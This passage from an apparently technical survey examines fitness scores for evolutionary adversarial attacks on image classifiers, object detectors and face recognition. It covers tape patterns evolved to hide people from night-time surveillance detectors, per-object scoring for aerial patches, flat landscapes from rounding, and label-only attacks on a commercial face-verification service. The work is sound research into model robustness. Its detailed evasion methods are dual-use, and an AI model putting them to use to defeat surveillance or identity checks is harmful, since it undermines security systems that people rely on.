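| GARSDC with one transferred perturbation as its start | 0.18 | 0.31 |
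| GARSDC with both transferred perturbations | 0.16 | 0.23 |

Replacing the score alone lowered the mAP by 0.03 to 0.04. On GFL, replacing only the starting population lowered it by 0.10. On YOLOX, a single transferred perturbation did not change PRFA's result, but using both in GARSDC lowered the mAP from 0.31 to 0.23. The combined score seems to help, but the starting population accounts for more of the improvement.

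GARSDC uses another score to decide whether to keep a patch. It multiplies each box's margin by the IoU between that box and the patch, and discards the patch if it overlaps no box. This weighting strongly favours small objects. A patch 40 pixels wide has an IoU of 0.64 inside a box 50 pixels wide, but only 0.01 inside a box 400 pixels wide. Liang and colleagues found that their gains came mainly on small and medium objects. They credit the division into smaller search areas, but the weighting may also have contributed.

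Discarding patches that touch no box may also throw out good candidates. For 62% of the detections that Navaratnarajah and colleagues analysed, the minimal set of pixels lay at least partly outside the box. Simple changes to pixels inside the box hid an object from YOLO more often than changes outside it (7.8% against 3.3%), but the successful changes outside covered less than a third of the area.

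### Combining objects, images and views

Most attacks on detectors have to score each candidate on several objects in one image, several images, or several views of a pattern that someone will wear or print. An attacker can combine these scores by taking their sum, mean or worst case, or keep a separate score for each object.

With a fixed number of objects or views, the sum and the mean rank candidates identically. Under both, a large success on some objects or views can offset failures on others. Suppose an attacker tests two patterns in 100 views each, where lower detector confidence is better for the attacker. With the first pattern, the detector's confidence that it sees a person is 0.05 in 90 views and 0.90 in the other 10, for a mean of 0.135. With the second, it is 0.20 in every view. The first pattern ranks higher by the mean, but at a threshold of 0.5 the detector finds its wearer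 in 10 views and never finds the wearer of the second. The second ranks higher by the worst case, because its highest confidence in any view is 0.20, compared with 0.90 for the first.

During the search, a worst-case score gives no credit for improvement in the other 99 views. It also depends on a single response, so one unusual view can decide a candidate's rank. A mean is steadier and usually provides more information for selection.

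Many recent attacks score a candidate by a mean. *Thermal Topology Collapse* (2026) searches for patches that hide pedestrians from infrared detectors, and its fitness is one minus the average confidence over transformed images. It uses particle swarm optimisation, which moves each candidate towards the best position it has found so far and the best found by any candidate. The algorithm picks these positions only by ranking their scores, so minimising the average confidence directly would make no difference. Doan and colleagues also average over detectors when they search for one perturbation that fools 16 networks at once.

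Some attackers add terms that don't depend on the detector's response. *LiDAttack* (2024), a genetic attack on detectors that use laser distance measurements, has a separate fitness formula for candidates that make the detector mistake the object for another type. That formula includes weighted terms for how far the added points are from the object and from one another.

### Near-infrared patterns scored by mean confidence

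*Physics-Based Adversarial Attack on Near-Infrared Human Detector for Nighttime Surveillance Camera Systems* (Niu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) used a mean over views to design clothing patterns. Many surveillance cameras light the scene at night with near-infrared lamps mounted around the lens. Under this light, the colours and textures of clothes mostly disappear. Reflective tape looks white to the camera and insulating tape looks black, whatever their visible colours, so a few strips can drastically change a person's appearance.

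A candidate is a list of 31 bits, one for each part of a digital human body, with 1 for white and 0 for black. In the main version the head, hands and feet stay black because tape is hard to attach there, which leaves 26 free bits, or about 67 million patterns. For each of the 1,000 patterns in a generation, the attacker paints the pattern onto 300 rendered figures in varied poses and camera positions, places them on real night-time backgrounds, and averages the detector's confidence. This takes 300,000 detector runs per generation, which is practical only with a local copy of the detector.

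Niu and colleagues then rescale the average confidence c of each pattern i:

fᵢ = (c_max − cᵢ) / (c_max − c_min)

The average confidences are rescaled so that the best pattern, which has the lowest confidence, gets 1 and the worst gets 0. A pattern's chance of selection is its share of the total. The selection is called ranking-based, but it uses the distances between the values as well as their order. Patterns with average confidences of 0.80, 0.70 and 0.60 have chances of 0, 1/3 and 2/3, as do patterns with 0.602, 0.601 and 0.600. The rescaling therefore still favors the better patterns when all of them are close together, but it can also magnify differences that come only from the choice of poses and backgrounds. One very poor pattern shrinks the differences between the others. With averages of 0.90, 0.31 and 0.30, the two better patterns have almost equal chances.

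Niu and colleagues searched on 8,560 rendered body shapes and tested on another 2,140. They attacked a standard YOLOv5 detector and a version they had trained further on near-infrared video. The success rate is the share of person detections that the pattern removes.

| Pattern | Standard: mean confidence | Standard: success | Further trained: mean confidence | Further trained: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
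| All black | 0.853 | 0.7% | 0.182 | 75.9% |
| All white | 0.567 | 23.2% | 0.262 | 58.4% |
| Random | 0.655 | 12.9% | 0.160 | 79.8% |
| Evolved, head, hands and feet black | 0.370 | 46.6% | 0.098 | 93.4% |
| Evolved, only the head black | 0.301 | 56.2% | 0.097 | 94.1% |

Within each detector, a lower mean confidence always goes with a higher success rate. This supports using the mean as a substitute for the real goal, at least for images of this kind. The search matters more on the standard detector, where random patterns rarely work. Random patterns already succeed about 80% of the time on the detector that was trained further, so a fitness function can add little there.

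In the physical test, people wore the tape while a camera recorded them from all sides. The evolved pattern removed 87.9% of the standard detector's detections on average, compared with 31.5% for an all-white pattern. The removal rate rose from 76.2% at three metres to 96.4% at five, and the average confidence fell from 0.152 to 0.038. Niu and colleagues say the attack is weaker close up because the black tape no longer looks fully black and the head, hands and feet become more visible. They did not test the worst case or the number of detections as the fitness, so the study shows that mean confidence works but not whether another score would work better.

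### One score for each object

When an image contains several objects, selecting candidates by an overall score can discard good patches. Suppose each candidate contains separate patches for two aircraft, and its score is the sum of the detector's confidences for them, where lower is better. The confidences are 0.8 and 0.2 for the parent, and 0.3 and 0.9 for the child. The child's total is worse (1.2 against 1.0), so ordinary differential evolution rejects it and loses its much better patches for the first aircraft.

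Guo, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *ColorFD*, designed an attack on aerial photographs to prevent this. It places four small squares of plain colour on each aircraft, and differential evolution adjusts their positions and colours. Each aircraft t has its own score:

fₜ = highest confidence of any box labelled "aircraft" with an IoU of at least 0.3 with aircraft t

The score fₜ for aircraft t is the highest confidence of any box that matches it, or zero if no box does. The overall fitness, which the attack minimises, is the sum of these scores. If the attack suppresses one box but another matching box replaces it with high confidence, fₜ stays high. A false detection on an empty runway matches no aircraft, so it adds nothing to the fitness.

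The separate scores also enter into selection, as follows.

1. If the child has a lower total than its parent, it replaces the parent.
2. Otherwise the attack looks for an aircraft on which the child did at least as well as the parent.
3. It copies the child's patches for that aircraft into the parent and queries the detector with the result.
4. It keeps the change if the total is no higher than before, and goes on to the next aircraft.

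In the example, the attack copies the patches for the first aircraft and leaves those for the second unchanged. If the patches act independently, the confidences become 0.3 and 0.2 and the total falls to 0.5. The attack must check this with one extra query for each aircraft it tries this way, because the errors that Doan and colleagues caused on the untouched half of an image suggest that the patches may not be independent. The method also needs variables that belong to particular objects, so it would not apply directly to a perturbation spread over the whole image, where any pixel may affect every box.

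Guo and colleagues tested ColorFD on 100 images with 407 aircraft, using a confidence threshold of 0.3 and up to 100 generations. The table gives the percentage of aircraft that each detector missed. It includes Bbox-Att, an earlier attack that also uses differential evolution but evolves the texture of its patches and has only one overall fitness. Key regions are parts of the aircraft that the attacker identified as sensitive by testing colours on them beforehand.

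| Attack | YOLOv3u | YOLOv5u | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7% | 1.5% | 3.9% |
| Random noise | 7.1% | 3.0% | 11.3% |
| Bbox-Att | 43.5% | 42.5% | 49.6% |
| ColorFD, free search | 71.5% | 70.8% | 95.1% |
| ColorFD, key regions only | 78.9% | 79.6% | 88.2% |

ColorFD did far better than Bbox-Att on all three detectors, even without key regions. We don't know how much of the gain comes from scoring each aircraft separately, because the two attacks also use different patches and Guo and colleagues did not test ColorFD with ordinary selection on the total score. Restricting the search to key regions raised the success rate by 7 to 9 percentage points on the two YOLO detectors but lowered it by 7 points on Faster R-CNN. Guo and colleagues suggest that Faster R-CNN's final confidences are a less reliable guide to its sensitive regions because it proposes regions before classifying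 them, and the attacker sees only the final result.

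## Why is the fitness landscape often flat, and how is that measured?

Plateaus are no surprise with a score that moves in steps, such as a detector's box count. A classifier's probabilities look continuous, yet a search that uses them can also go many generations without progress. Three different difficulties can cause this:

- On a plateau, neighbouring candidates score the same.
- Success is *sparse* when only a few of the possible changes have any real effect on the score. If one pixel in a hundred matters, the scores of the other ninety-nine say little about where it is.
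- A *local optimum* is a candidate with no better neighbour. A landscape with many of them can trap a search far from the best candidate.

These difficulties have different remedies, so it helps to know which one an attack faces. On a plateau, a population can drift until it reaches a candidate with at least one better neighbour, which *The Road to VEGAS* (Marmion, Dhaenens and colleagues, 2011) calls a *portal*. If every neighbour is worse, the search has to accept a worse candidate or make a larger jump. The difficulties can also occur together, as plateaus and sparse success usually do when the score is yes-or-no.

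### Saturation and rounding

Some plateaus come from the way computers store numbers. Suppose a network has two classes and the true class's logit is 20 above the other's. The true class's probability is 1/(1 + e⁻²⁰), or about 1 − 2 × 10⁻⁹. In the common 32-bit format, the numbers just below 1 are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart, so the computer rounds this probability to exactly 1. The format can still represent the other class's probability, about 2 × 10⁻⁹, because its numbers are much closer together near zero.

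If a mutation narrows the gap to 17.5, the runner-up's probability rises twelvefold, but the true class's stored probability is still 1, so an attacker who minimises p(y) sees no progress. Cross-entropy on the true class doesn't help, because the logarithm of 1 is 0 for both candidates. The probability margin doesn't help either, because 1 − 2 × 10⁻⁹ also rounds to 1. The logit margin still works, because it falls from 20 to 17.5.

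Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, call the point where the largest probability rounds to exactly 1 the "precision cliff". They measure the gap between the top logit and all the others combined, and put the cliff at about 16.6 in 32-bit arithmetic and 36.7 in 64-bit. In the 16-bit format bfloat16, it is only 5.5, a probability of about 99.6%. Small probabilities, however, stay accurate in 32-bit arithmetic up to a gap of about 88, then lose precision and become zero at about 103, according to *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025).

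Targeted attacks mostly avoid the problem because the target's probability starts near zero, where floating-point numbers are precise. Whether they do depends on the formula, however. Huawei's version of the GenAttack score, which subtracts the other classes' total probability from p(t), ranks candidates the same way as log p(t) in exact arithmetic. But in 32-bit arithmetic, if p(t) rises from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸, Huawei's score stays at −1 while log p(t) rises by 2.3.

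Saturation also occurs in real networks. In attacks on classifiers that read marked ballots, *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) found gradients of zero at the softmax layer and traced them to 32-bit arithmetic. Those attacks used gradients, but a score saturated for the same reason would be just as flat for an evolutionary search.

The fitness landscape can also be flat late in an attack. In *How the Softmax Output is Misleading*, Ozbulak, De Neve and Van Messem (2018) changed a photograph of an arctic fox until the classifier ResNet-50 labelled it "radio" with a confidence of 1. They then continued the attack and produced three versions with the same confidence, even though their largest logits were about 100, 500 and 4,000. For comparison, no genuine image in the ImageNet validation set had a logit above about 52. An attacker reaches this plateau only by continuing past the first error to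 get a very confident one.

A service that rounds its probabilities to two decimals creates a much wider plateau.

| Logit gap | True class, 32-bit | Runner-up, 32-bit | True class, two decimals | Runner-up, two decimals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 17.5 | 1 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.000045 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 6 | 0.9975 | 0.0025 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
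| 5 | 0.9933 | 0.0067 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.8808 | 0.1192 | 0.88 | 0.12 |

The reported values don't change until the gap falls to about 5.3, nearly three quarters of the way from 20 to 0, where the model makes an error. Using the runner-up's probability doesn't help the attacker, because rounding to two decimals is as coarse near zero as it is near one. The logit margin doesn't help either, since the attacker would have to compute it from the rounded probabilities.

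When the gap is below 5.3, whether a mutation changes the score depends on the mutation's size. Narrowing the gap from 3.0 to 2.9 leaves the true class's reported probability at 0.95, but narrowing it from 2.0 to 1.9 lowers it from 0.88 to 0.87. The problem is worst for targeted attacks. If a target class starts at 0.0001, its probability has to grow fiftyfold, to 0.005, before the service reports a nonzero value.

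Rounding the input flattens the landscape in another way. *MoCo-EA* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested a defence that rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 0.2 before the network sees it. With an L-infinity budget of 8/255, or 0.031, changing a pixel has no effect unless its original value lies within 0.031 of a rounding threshold. If pixel values were spread evenly, that would be true of about 31% of them. Four gradient attacks fooled this defended CIFAR-10 network on at most 13.5% of images. The paper's own attack, which also uses gradients but keeps a population of different perturbations, reached 53.8%. Some of these perturbations evidently crossed thresholds that could not be found from the gradients.

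### Two measures along a random walk

To measure how flat or rugged a landscape is, a researcher can take a *random walk* through it. The walk starts from a random candidate, mutates it again and again without any selection, and records the fitness F at every step. Two numbers then summarise the record. The first is *neutrality*, the share of steps that hardly change the fitness:

neutrality = (number of steps with |F(t+1) − F(t)| ≤ ε) / (number of steps)

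Here ε is a small tolerance, not the perturbation budget. The second is the *autocorrelation* between successive values, where F̄ is the average fitness over the walk:

r = Σ (F(t) − F̄)(F(t+1) − F̄) / Σ (F(t) − F̄)²

The landscape is smooth when r is close to 1, because neighbours have similar fitness, and *rugged* when r is close to 0, because a candidate's fitness is a poor predictor of its neighbours'. *Measuring the Evolvability Landscape to study Neutrality* (2007) also gives the correlation length, −1/log r, which estimates how many steps the similarity lasts. For r = 0.9, it is about 9.5 steps.

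As an example, a short walk on a two-class network is scored once by the logit margin and once by the true-class probability to two decimals.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit margin | 6.0 | 5.6 | 5.8 | 5.4 | 5.0 | 4.6 | 4.8 | 4.4 |
| Rounded p(y) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

With ε = 0, the neutrality is 0 for the logit margin and 6/7 (86%) for the rounded probability. The autocorrelation is 0.55 for the margin and 0.63 for the rounded probability. Six of the rounded score's seven steps leave it unchanged, so selection has no difference to act on, yet autocorrelation alone would suggest that it is the smoother and easier score. If the walk had stopped at step 3, the rounded score would have had no variance, so its autocorrelation would have been undefined.

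The same pattern appears in measurements from software testing. Sahin, Zhang and Arcuri (2025), in *Causes and Effects of Fitness Landscapes in System Test Generation*, took random walks of 1,000 steps while generating tests for 23 web services. Autocorrelation averaged 0.865, which suggests a smooth landscape, but the longest stretch of unchanged fitness took up 82% of the walk on average. They add that a landscape can be both neutral and rugged.

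How much a plateau hurts may depend on the algorithm. Iman, Wei and Ahn (2026), in *Diagnosing Optimizer-Landscape Interaction via Representation in Subset Selection Multitasking*, compared five ways to encode the problem of choosing fingers for piano music. All five landscapes had an autocorrelation above 0.90, but their neutrality varied widely. When each piece was a separate problem, higher neutrality was correlated with worse results for genetic algorithms and better results for CMA-ES, but had little correlation with the results of differential evolution. These correlations come from a single kind of problem, so they may not carry over to images.

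No study seems to have applied either measure to adversarial attacks. The nearest work concerns building or training neural networks. *A Study of Fitness Landscapes for Neuroevolution* (2020) measures autocorrelation when evolution designs a network, and *Loss Surface Modality of Feed-Forward Neural Network Architectures* (2019) analyses the landscape of the training error. The number of queries can't be the obstacle, since a walk of 1,000 steps takes about 1,000 queries, far fewer than many attacks use.

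Anyone who tried it would have to choose ε carefully. Iman and colleagues set it to 0.1% of the range of changes seen in a single step. For a rank-based attack, ε = 0 makes more sense because even a difference of 10⁻¹² decides which candidate survives. Setting ε = 0 also gives the same neutrality for p(y) and log p(y), apart from rounding, whereas the choice of formula changes the autocorrelation even when it has no effect on the search. A random walk may also never visit the places a real search would, so *A Study of Fitness Landscapes for Neuroevolution* uses walks that involve selection.

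### How rare are the pixels that work?

The one-pixel attack offers some indirect evidence on sparsity. Su and colleagues compared it with random search, which repeatedly tries changing a random pixel to a random colour. The table shows the share of Kaggle CIFAR-10 images whose label each method changed.

| Method | All convolutional network | Network in Network | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pixels | 49.70% | 41.72% | 15.57% |
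| Differential evolution | 68.71% | 72.85% | 63.53% |

Random search did surprisingly well on the first two networks. On VGG16 it rarely worked, while evolution succeeded about four times as often. One would expect this if effective pixels are rarer on VGG16 but the scores still help somewhat in finding them.

How rare they are depends on the number of random attempts, and Su and colleagues' account of this is unclear. They say that the random search makes 100 attempts per image, but also that both methods used 80,000 evaluations. If a share q of all one-pixel changes fools the network, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

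1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

An attack has a 50% chance of succeeding within 100 attempts if about one change in 145 works, and within 80,000 attempts if about one in 115,000 does. The same success rate could therefore mean that effective changes are fairly common or extremely rare, depending on the number of attempts.

The budget also affects what we can conclude about the fitness function from the comparison. Evolution needed between 12,400 and 20,000 evaluations on average for these networks. If the random search really had only 100 attempts, much of evolution's lead may come from trying more pixels rather than choosing them better. The networks had also already misclassified some of the Kaggle images, which probably lie close to a decision boundary. Su and colleagues report no random baseline for the original CIFAR-10 images, where the attack succeeded much less often.

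Plots of the true-class probability over 100 generations show a smooth fall on some images and an abrupt drop from one generation to the next on others. A sparse landscape would produce an abrupt drop when the search finally hits an effective pixel, but a steep slope could produce one too. The plots cover only images on which the attack succeeded, so they don't show how flat the landscape was in failed searches.

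Effective pixels seem to cluster. *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* (2019) took successful attacks and applied the same change at other positions, without any further search. A randomly chosen position rarely worked, but one of the eight pixels adjacent to the original worked much more often. This helps an attacker who mutates positions in small steps, because a candidate next to an effective pixel has a fair chance of being effective itself, but it doesn't help the attacker find the first cluster.

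### Repeated searches with different endings

Zarzecki and Arabas argue that adversarial attacks have many local optima and would therefore make a good benchmark for global optimisation. To show this, they ran a simple local search on the same image with many random seeds (1,000 according to the text, though some captions say 100). The search starts from the unmodified image, raises one randomly chosen value at a time, and keeps each change that doesn't lower the score. Once the label changes, the search goes back through the altered values and reduces each as far as it can while keeping the image misclassified.

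The runs ended with different perturbations, which varied in quality. Some parts of an image never changed, and others changed only in some runs. Zarzecki and Arabas conclude that the landscape has many local optima.

However, this search would give different answers even on a landscape with a single best solution. Suppose a linear classifier changes its label as soon as the changes to two pixels add up to 1. The smallest successful perturbation changes each pixel by 0.5 and has an L2 length of 0.71. One run might stop at 0.7 and 0.3 (length 0.76), and another at 0.2 and 0.8 (length 0.82). Both runs are stuck, because reducing either change alone would restore the original label. A mutation that reduces one change while increasing the other could move either run to the best solution. The experiment therefore shows that a search which changes one value at a time can stop in many places, not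 that the landscape has many separate peaks.

### Seven optimisers with and without a penalty

Zarzecki and Arabas then compared seven algorithms: a genetic algorithm, plain differential evolution, three self-adjusting versions of it (JADE, SADE and SHADE), the grey wolf optimiser (GWO), which moves candidates towards the three best, and INFO, which uses weighted averages of candidates. Each had a population of 500 and up to 500 iterations, with default settings. The score to maximise was

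−log p(y) − α·‖δ‖₂²

where δ is the perturbation and α the penalty weight. The targets were a small convolutional network for CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18 for ImageNet. Every reported success rate is a multiple of 1/77 on CIFAR-10 and of 1/20 on ImageNet, which suggests that the experiments used 77 and 20 images. If so, one ImageNet image is worth five percentage points.

The table shows the success rates on CIFAR-10 with an L-infinity budget of 0.2 and on ImageNet with a budget of 0.1.

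| Algorithm | CIFAR-10, α = 0 | α = 0.1 | α = 1 | α = 10 | α = 100 | ImageNet, α = 0 | α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm | 57.14% | 97.40% | 92.21% | 75.32% | 63.64% | 55% | 90% |
| Differential evolution | 59.74% | 74.03% | 74.03% | 72.73% | 74.03% | 60% | 80% |
| JADE | 54.55% | 81.82% | 74.03% | 72.73% | 72.73% | 55% | 80% |
| SADE | 55.84% | 66.23% | 68.83% | 68.83% | 68.83% | 55% | 80% |
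| SHADE | 55.84% | 89.61% | 76.62% | 72.73% | 71.43% | 55% | 80% |
| GWO | 10.39% | 62.34% | 79.22% | 77.92% | 79.22% | 10% | 90% |
| INFO | 53.25% | 53.25% | 54.55% | 54.55% | 51.95% | 50% | 50% |

With a budget of 0.01, no algorithm fooled the ImageNet network, and few attacks on CIFAR-10 succeeded. With a budget of 0.2 on ImageNet, five algorithms reached 100% success at α = 0.1, while SHADE reached 95% and INFO 85%.

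A small penalty appears to raise the success rate greatly. The time of the first success points to a different explanation from the one Zarzecki and Arabas suggest, which is that the penalty pulls the population towards perturbations that both cross the boundary and stay small. Without a penalty, nearly every successful run succeeded at step 1, and hundreds of further iterations turned almost no failures into successes. Zarzecki and Arabas call these steps queries, but they must be iterations, because a single iteration tests 500 candidates. The unpenalised success rates of 53% to 60% are therefore probably close to what random perturbations achieve. INFO's successes also came almost entirely at step 1, with or without a penalty, and its success rate hardly changed.

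A plateau caused by saturation of the true-class probability is unlikely to fully explain this, because the average −log p(y) on CIFAR-10 with the smallest budget was about 0.2, which corresponds to a probability of roughly 0.8. The probability may still have saturated on some images, but even there a penalty would only favour smaller perturbations, without showing which is closer to an error.

The final scores also suggest that the unpenalised searches weren't working properly. With a budget of 0.2, the genetic algorithm reached an average score of 1.69 without a penalty, and that score was just −log p(y). At α = 0.1 it reached 2.63 after subtracting a penalty of about 0.6, so −log p(y) must have been about 3.2. A search that maximises only −log p(y) should not reach a much lower value of it than a search that also has to keep a penalty small. The unpenalised runs may have stopped early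 or been misconfigured, so the rise from 57.14% to 97.40% is weak evidence that a penalty smooths the landscape.

The reported results also don't match the printed formula, which squares the perturbation's L2 length. At α = 10, the genetic algorithm's successful perturbations had an average size of 0.1063 per value. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the L2 length is 0.1063 × √3072, or 5.9. The penalty would be 59 with the plain length and 347 with its square. The reported average score is −54.33, which fits the plain length. Anyone who reuses these weights with the printed formula would apply a much heavier penalty.

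At α = 100, a random starting perturbation would score about −640, but the best scores reported for differential evolution averaged −752. Differential evolution never replaces a candidate with a worse one, so the reported values can't simply be the best scores of a search that maximises this function.

The success rate fell at high weights because the penalty outweighed the −log p(y) term. At α = 100, the genetic algorithm's penalty was more than 500 and −log p(y) was only a few units, so selection acted almost entirely on size. The success rate was 63.64%, not far above the rate without a penalty.

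### Paths between successful perturbations

Kim and colleagues' results point away from a landscape of isolated peaks. They used a gradient attack from two random starting points to find two successful perturbations of the same image, δ₁ and δ₂, and then looked for a path between them on which every point still fools the network. The path is a *Bézier curve*, which bends towards a control point δ_c:

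B(t) = (1 − t)²·δ₁ + 2t(1 − t)·δ_c + t²·δ₂

B(t) moves from the first perturbation to the second as t goes from 0 to 1. Kim and colleagues used gradient steps to adjust the control point and keep the network's error high along the curve. They tested 50 points between the ends.

| Test on ImageNet | Straight line | Optimised curve |
|---|---|---|
| One image | 97.6% to 100% | 100% |
| Two images of the same class | 29.0% to 37.4% | 98.6% to 99.7% |
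| Two images of different classes | 11.8% to 35.1% | 98.6% to 99.8% |

Each percentage is the share of points on the path that succeeded, reported separately for three ways of measuring size. In the tests with two images, a point had to fool the network on both. For a single image, even a straight line nearly always worked. A straight line from 0.7 and 0.3 to 0.2 and 0.8 also works in the two-pixel example, because the changes add up to 1 at every point. Zarzecki and Arabas's different endings could therefore belong to one connected region of successful perturbations.

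The two experiments don't directly contradict each other, because Kim and colleagues checked only that points on the path succeed, and a connected region can still contain many local optima for the score or for perturbation size. Their starting perturbations came from an attack that pushes images far past the point where the label changes, whereas Zarzecki and Arabas shrank theirs until they only just succeeded. The single-image tests covered just 25 cases per dataset, all pictures of cats. Kim and colleagues offer a geometric argument for why such paths should exist in common networks, but describe it as an intuition rather than a proof.

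They also used the curves in place of ordinary crossover in an evolutionary attack. On CIFAR-10 with an L-infinity budget, this raised the success rate from 93.3% to 100% and cut the average number of network evaluations from 12,329 to 628. But the attack needs gradients to bend each curve, so an attacker with only score access couldn't use it. Such an attacker could still try points on the straight line between two successful perturbations of an image, for example to look for a smaller one. Before the first success, there are no successful perturbations to connect, and even when they form a single connected region, a plateau can still surround it.

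## What can be scored when only the label comes back?

With label-only access, the obvious fitness function scores a candidate 1 if the network's label is wrong and 0 if it is right. Every candidate scores 0 until the first success, so until then the search amounts to guessing. If a share q of candidates fools the network, the chance that the first success comes at query n is (1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹·q, and the average wait is 1/q queries. For q = 0.0001, the average is 10,000 queries, but 37% of attacks would still have found nothing by then, and a 95% chance of success takes about 30,000. Breeding can lengthen the wait, because children resemble their parents and tend to repeat their failures. The score doesn't help after the first success either, because every candidate that fools the network scores 1, however large its perturbation.

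An attacker who sees only labels can start by ignoring the perturbation budget. Enough random noise changes the label of almost any image, and for a targeted attack, a photograph of the target class already has the right label. These starting images look nothing like the original, so they are useless as adversarial examples, but the attacker can improve them by moving them closer to the original while keeping the label.

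### Shrinking an error

The attacker can now score candidates by their distance to the original image x:

fitness = ‖x̂ − x‖₂ if the label is wrong, and ∞ otherwise

The score is the distance from the original image, and lower is better. This is the second stage of a two-stage score, used without the first. Suppose the original shows a panda, and the attacker starts from a photograph of a bear at an L2 distance of 40. The attacker first uses *bisection*, testing points on the straight line between the two images and halving the interval each time. The network outputs bear at a distance of 20, panda at 10, bear at 15 and bear at 12.5. After these four queries, the closest image labeled bear is 12.5 from the original, and the *decision boundary*, where the label changes, lies between 10 and 12.5.

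The attacker then mutates the image at 12.5 and gets three children.

| Child | Distance to original | Label | Fitness | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.1 | bear | 12.1 | becomes the new parent |
| 2 | 11.8 | panda | ∞ | rejected, error lost |
| 3 | 12.9 | bear | 12.9 | rejected, further away |

The attacker didn't need to query the network about the third child, because they can compute distances on their own and already knew that this child was worse than its parent. The attacker needs the label only to find out whether a closer candidate is allowed.

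The attack now always has an adversarial example, so the result to report is the size of the perturbation after a given number of queries. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) describes the same two stages, a search for the boundary and then refinement, as typical of label-only attacks. The best-known early example, the Boundary Attack (2017), keeps a single image and samples small steps towards the original. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (2019) notes that the Boundary Attack wastes queries on steps after which the image is no longer adversarial.

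### A covariance-adapting attack on face recognition

*Efficient Decision-based Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition* (Dong, Su et al., 2019) uses this score in an evolution strategy. The attack keeps one candidate, adds random noise to it and accepts the result only if it is closer to the original and still fools the network.

Adding plain noise almost never brings an image closer to the original. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random step is nearly perpendicular to the direction of the original, so a step of length 1 from a distance of 10 increases the distance to √(10² + 1²) = 10.05. Dong, Su and colleagues prove that the chance of getting closer shrinks at least as fast as 1/n², where n is the number of input values. For their face images (n = 37,632), with equal variance in every direction and the noise level they chose, the chance is at most one in 35,000 per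 step. They therefore add a pull towards the original. If the pull covers 2% of the distance, the same step reduces the distance to √(9.8² + 1²) = 9.85. The pull gets stronger when more than a fifth of recent steps succeed and weaker when fewer do.

The search runs on a compressed perturbation of 45 by 45 pixels and changes a twentieth of its values at a time. It is more likely to change values that varied in earlier successful steps, which it tracks with a diagonal covariance matrix.

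The table shows results for 500 pairs of photographs, each pair showing the same person. The attack had to make the network SphereFace classify each pair as two different people. The figures are the square roots of the reported mean squared errors, which is roughly the typical change per pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
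| Evolution strategy | 0.040 | 0.0094 | 0.0058 | 0.0036 |
| Boundary Attack | 0.152 | 0.096 | 0.026 | 0.0044 |
| Optimisation of directions | 0.110 | 0.054 | 0.036 | 0.0084 |
| NES with a score estimated from labels | 0.374 | 0.195 | 0.155 | 0.086 |

At 5,000 queries, the evolution strategy was far ahead of the Boundary Attack. The paper's figure of "about 30 times smaller" compares squared errors, and is equivalent to a factor of about six in the measure used here. By 100,000 queries, the Boundary Attack had nearly caught up.

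In tests with 10,000 queries, covariance adaptation reduced the typical change only from 0.0161 to 0.0155. Choosing which values to change brought it down to 0.013, and the full attack, which also compresses the perturbation, reached 0.0058.

The attack also worked on a commercial face-verification service from Tencent, with a typical change of 0.050 after 10,000 queries, compared with about 0.13 for the two rival attacks. The test covered only ten pairs. The service returned a similarity score, which Dong, Su and colleagues reduced to a yes or no at a threshold of 90, so a real attacker would have had more information than this attack used.

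### Estimating a graded score from labels

The weakest attack in the table uses the other main substitute for a missing score. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, proposed testing how well an error survives random noise. The attacker makes m copies of a candidate, adds different small noise to each, and counts how many get the target label:

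estimated score = (copies with the target label) / m

A candidate well inside the target region scores 1, and one close to the boundary might score 0.6. If the service returns a ranked list of labels, the attacker can also give partial credit when the target label is second or third.

Each score takes m queries, one per copy, instead of one. With 50 copies, an evolutionary attack with a population of 25 would use 1,250 queries per generation. The estimate would also be coarse, since it could change only in steps of 2 percentage points. Distinguishing a true share of 50% from one of 55% with reasonable confidence takes about 800 copies of each candidate.

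A search that uses estimated scores still needs a good starting point. If a candidate is so far from the target region that none of its copies reach it, the score is 0 and the search is back on the plateau. Ilyas and colleagues therefore start from an image of the target class and gradually move it towards the original image. They ran targeted attacks on Inception-v3 with an L-infinity budget of 0.05 and three levels of access.

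| Access | Success | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| All probabilities | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| Top label and its probability | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| Top label only | 90% | 2.7 million |

The last two attacks use nearly the same procedure, except that the label-only version needs 50 queries for each score. 49,624 times 50 is about 2.5 million, so estimating scores accounts for almost the whole difference in queries. In the face-recognition comparison, each update took about 1,000 queries (25 copies for each of 40 trial perturbations), so even the longest run allowed this method only about 100 updates.

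The distance to the decision boundary in a given direction is a graded score that takes fewer queries. The attacker evolves or optimises the direction, and uses bisection to find how far to go before the label changes. Ten halvings narrow a range of 10 to about 0.01. Every direction that reaches an error gets a finite score, so the search doesn't have to reject candidates that are no longer misclassified, but each score still takes several queries. The "optimisation of directions" in the table works this way.

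### EvolBA

*EvolBA* (Tajima and Ono, 2024), spelled EvoIBA in Dong and colleagues' survey, uses the L2 distance as the fitness and adds a penalty of 1,000 if the model no longer misclassifies the candidate. It searches with a form of CMA-ES that stores only the diagonal of the covariance matrix, which lets it evolve all 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 colour image without compression. Each generation works as follows.

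1. The attacker bisects between the starting image and the original to find a point on the decision boundary.
2. CMA-ES samples 117 candidates around that point, and the attacker queries them all.
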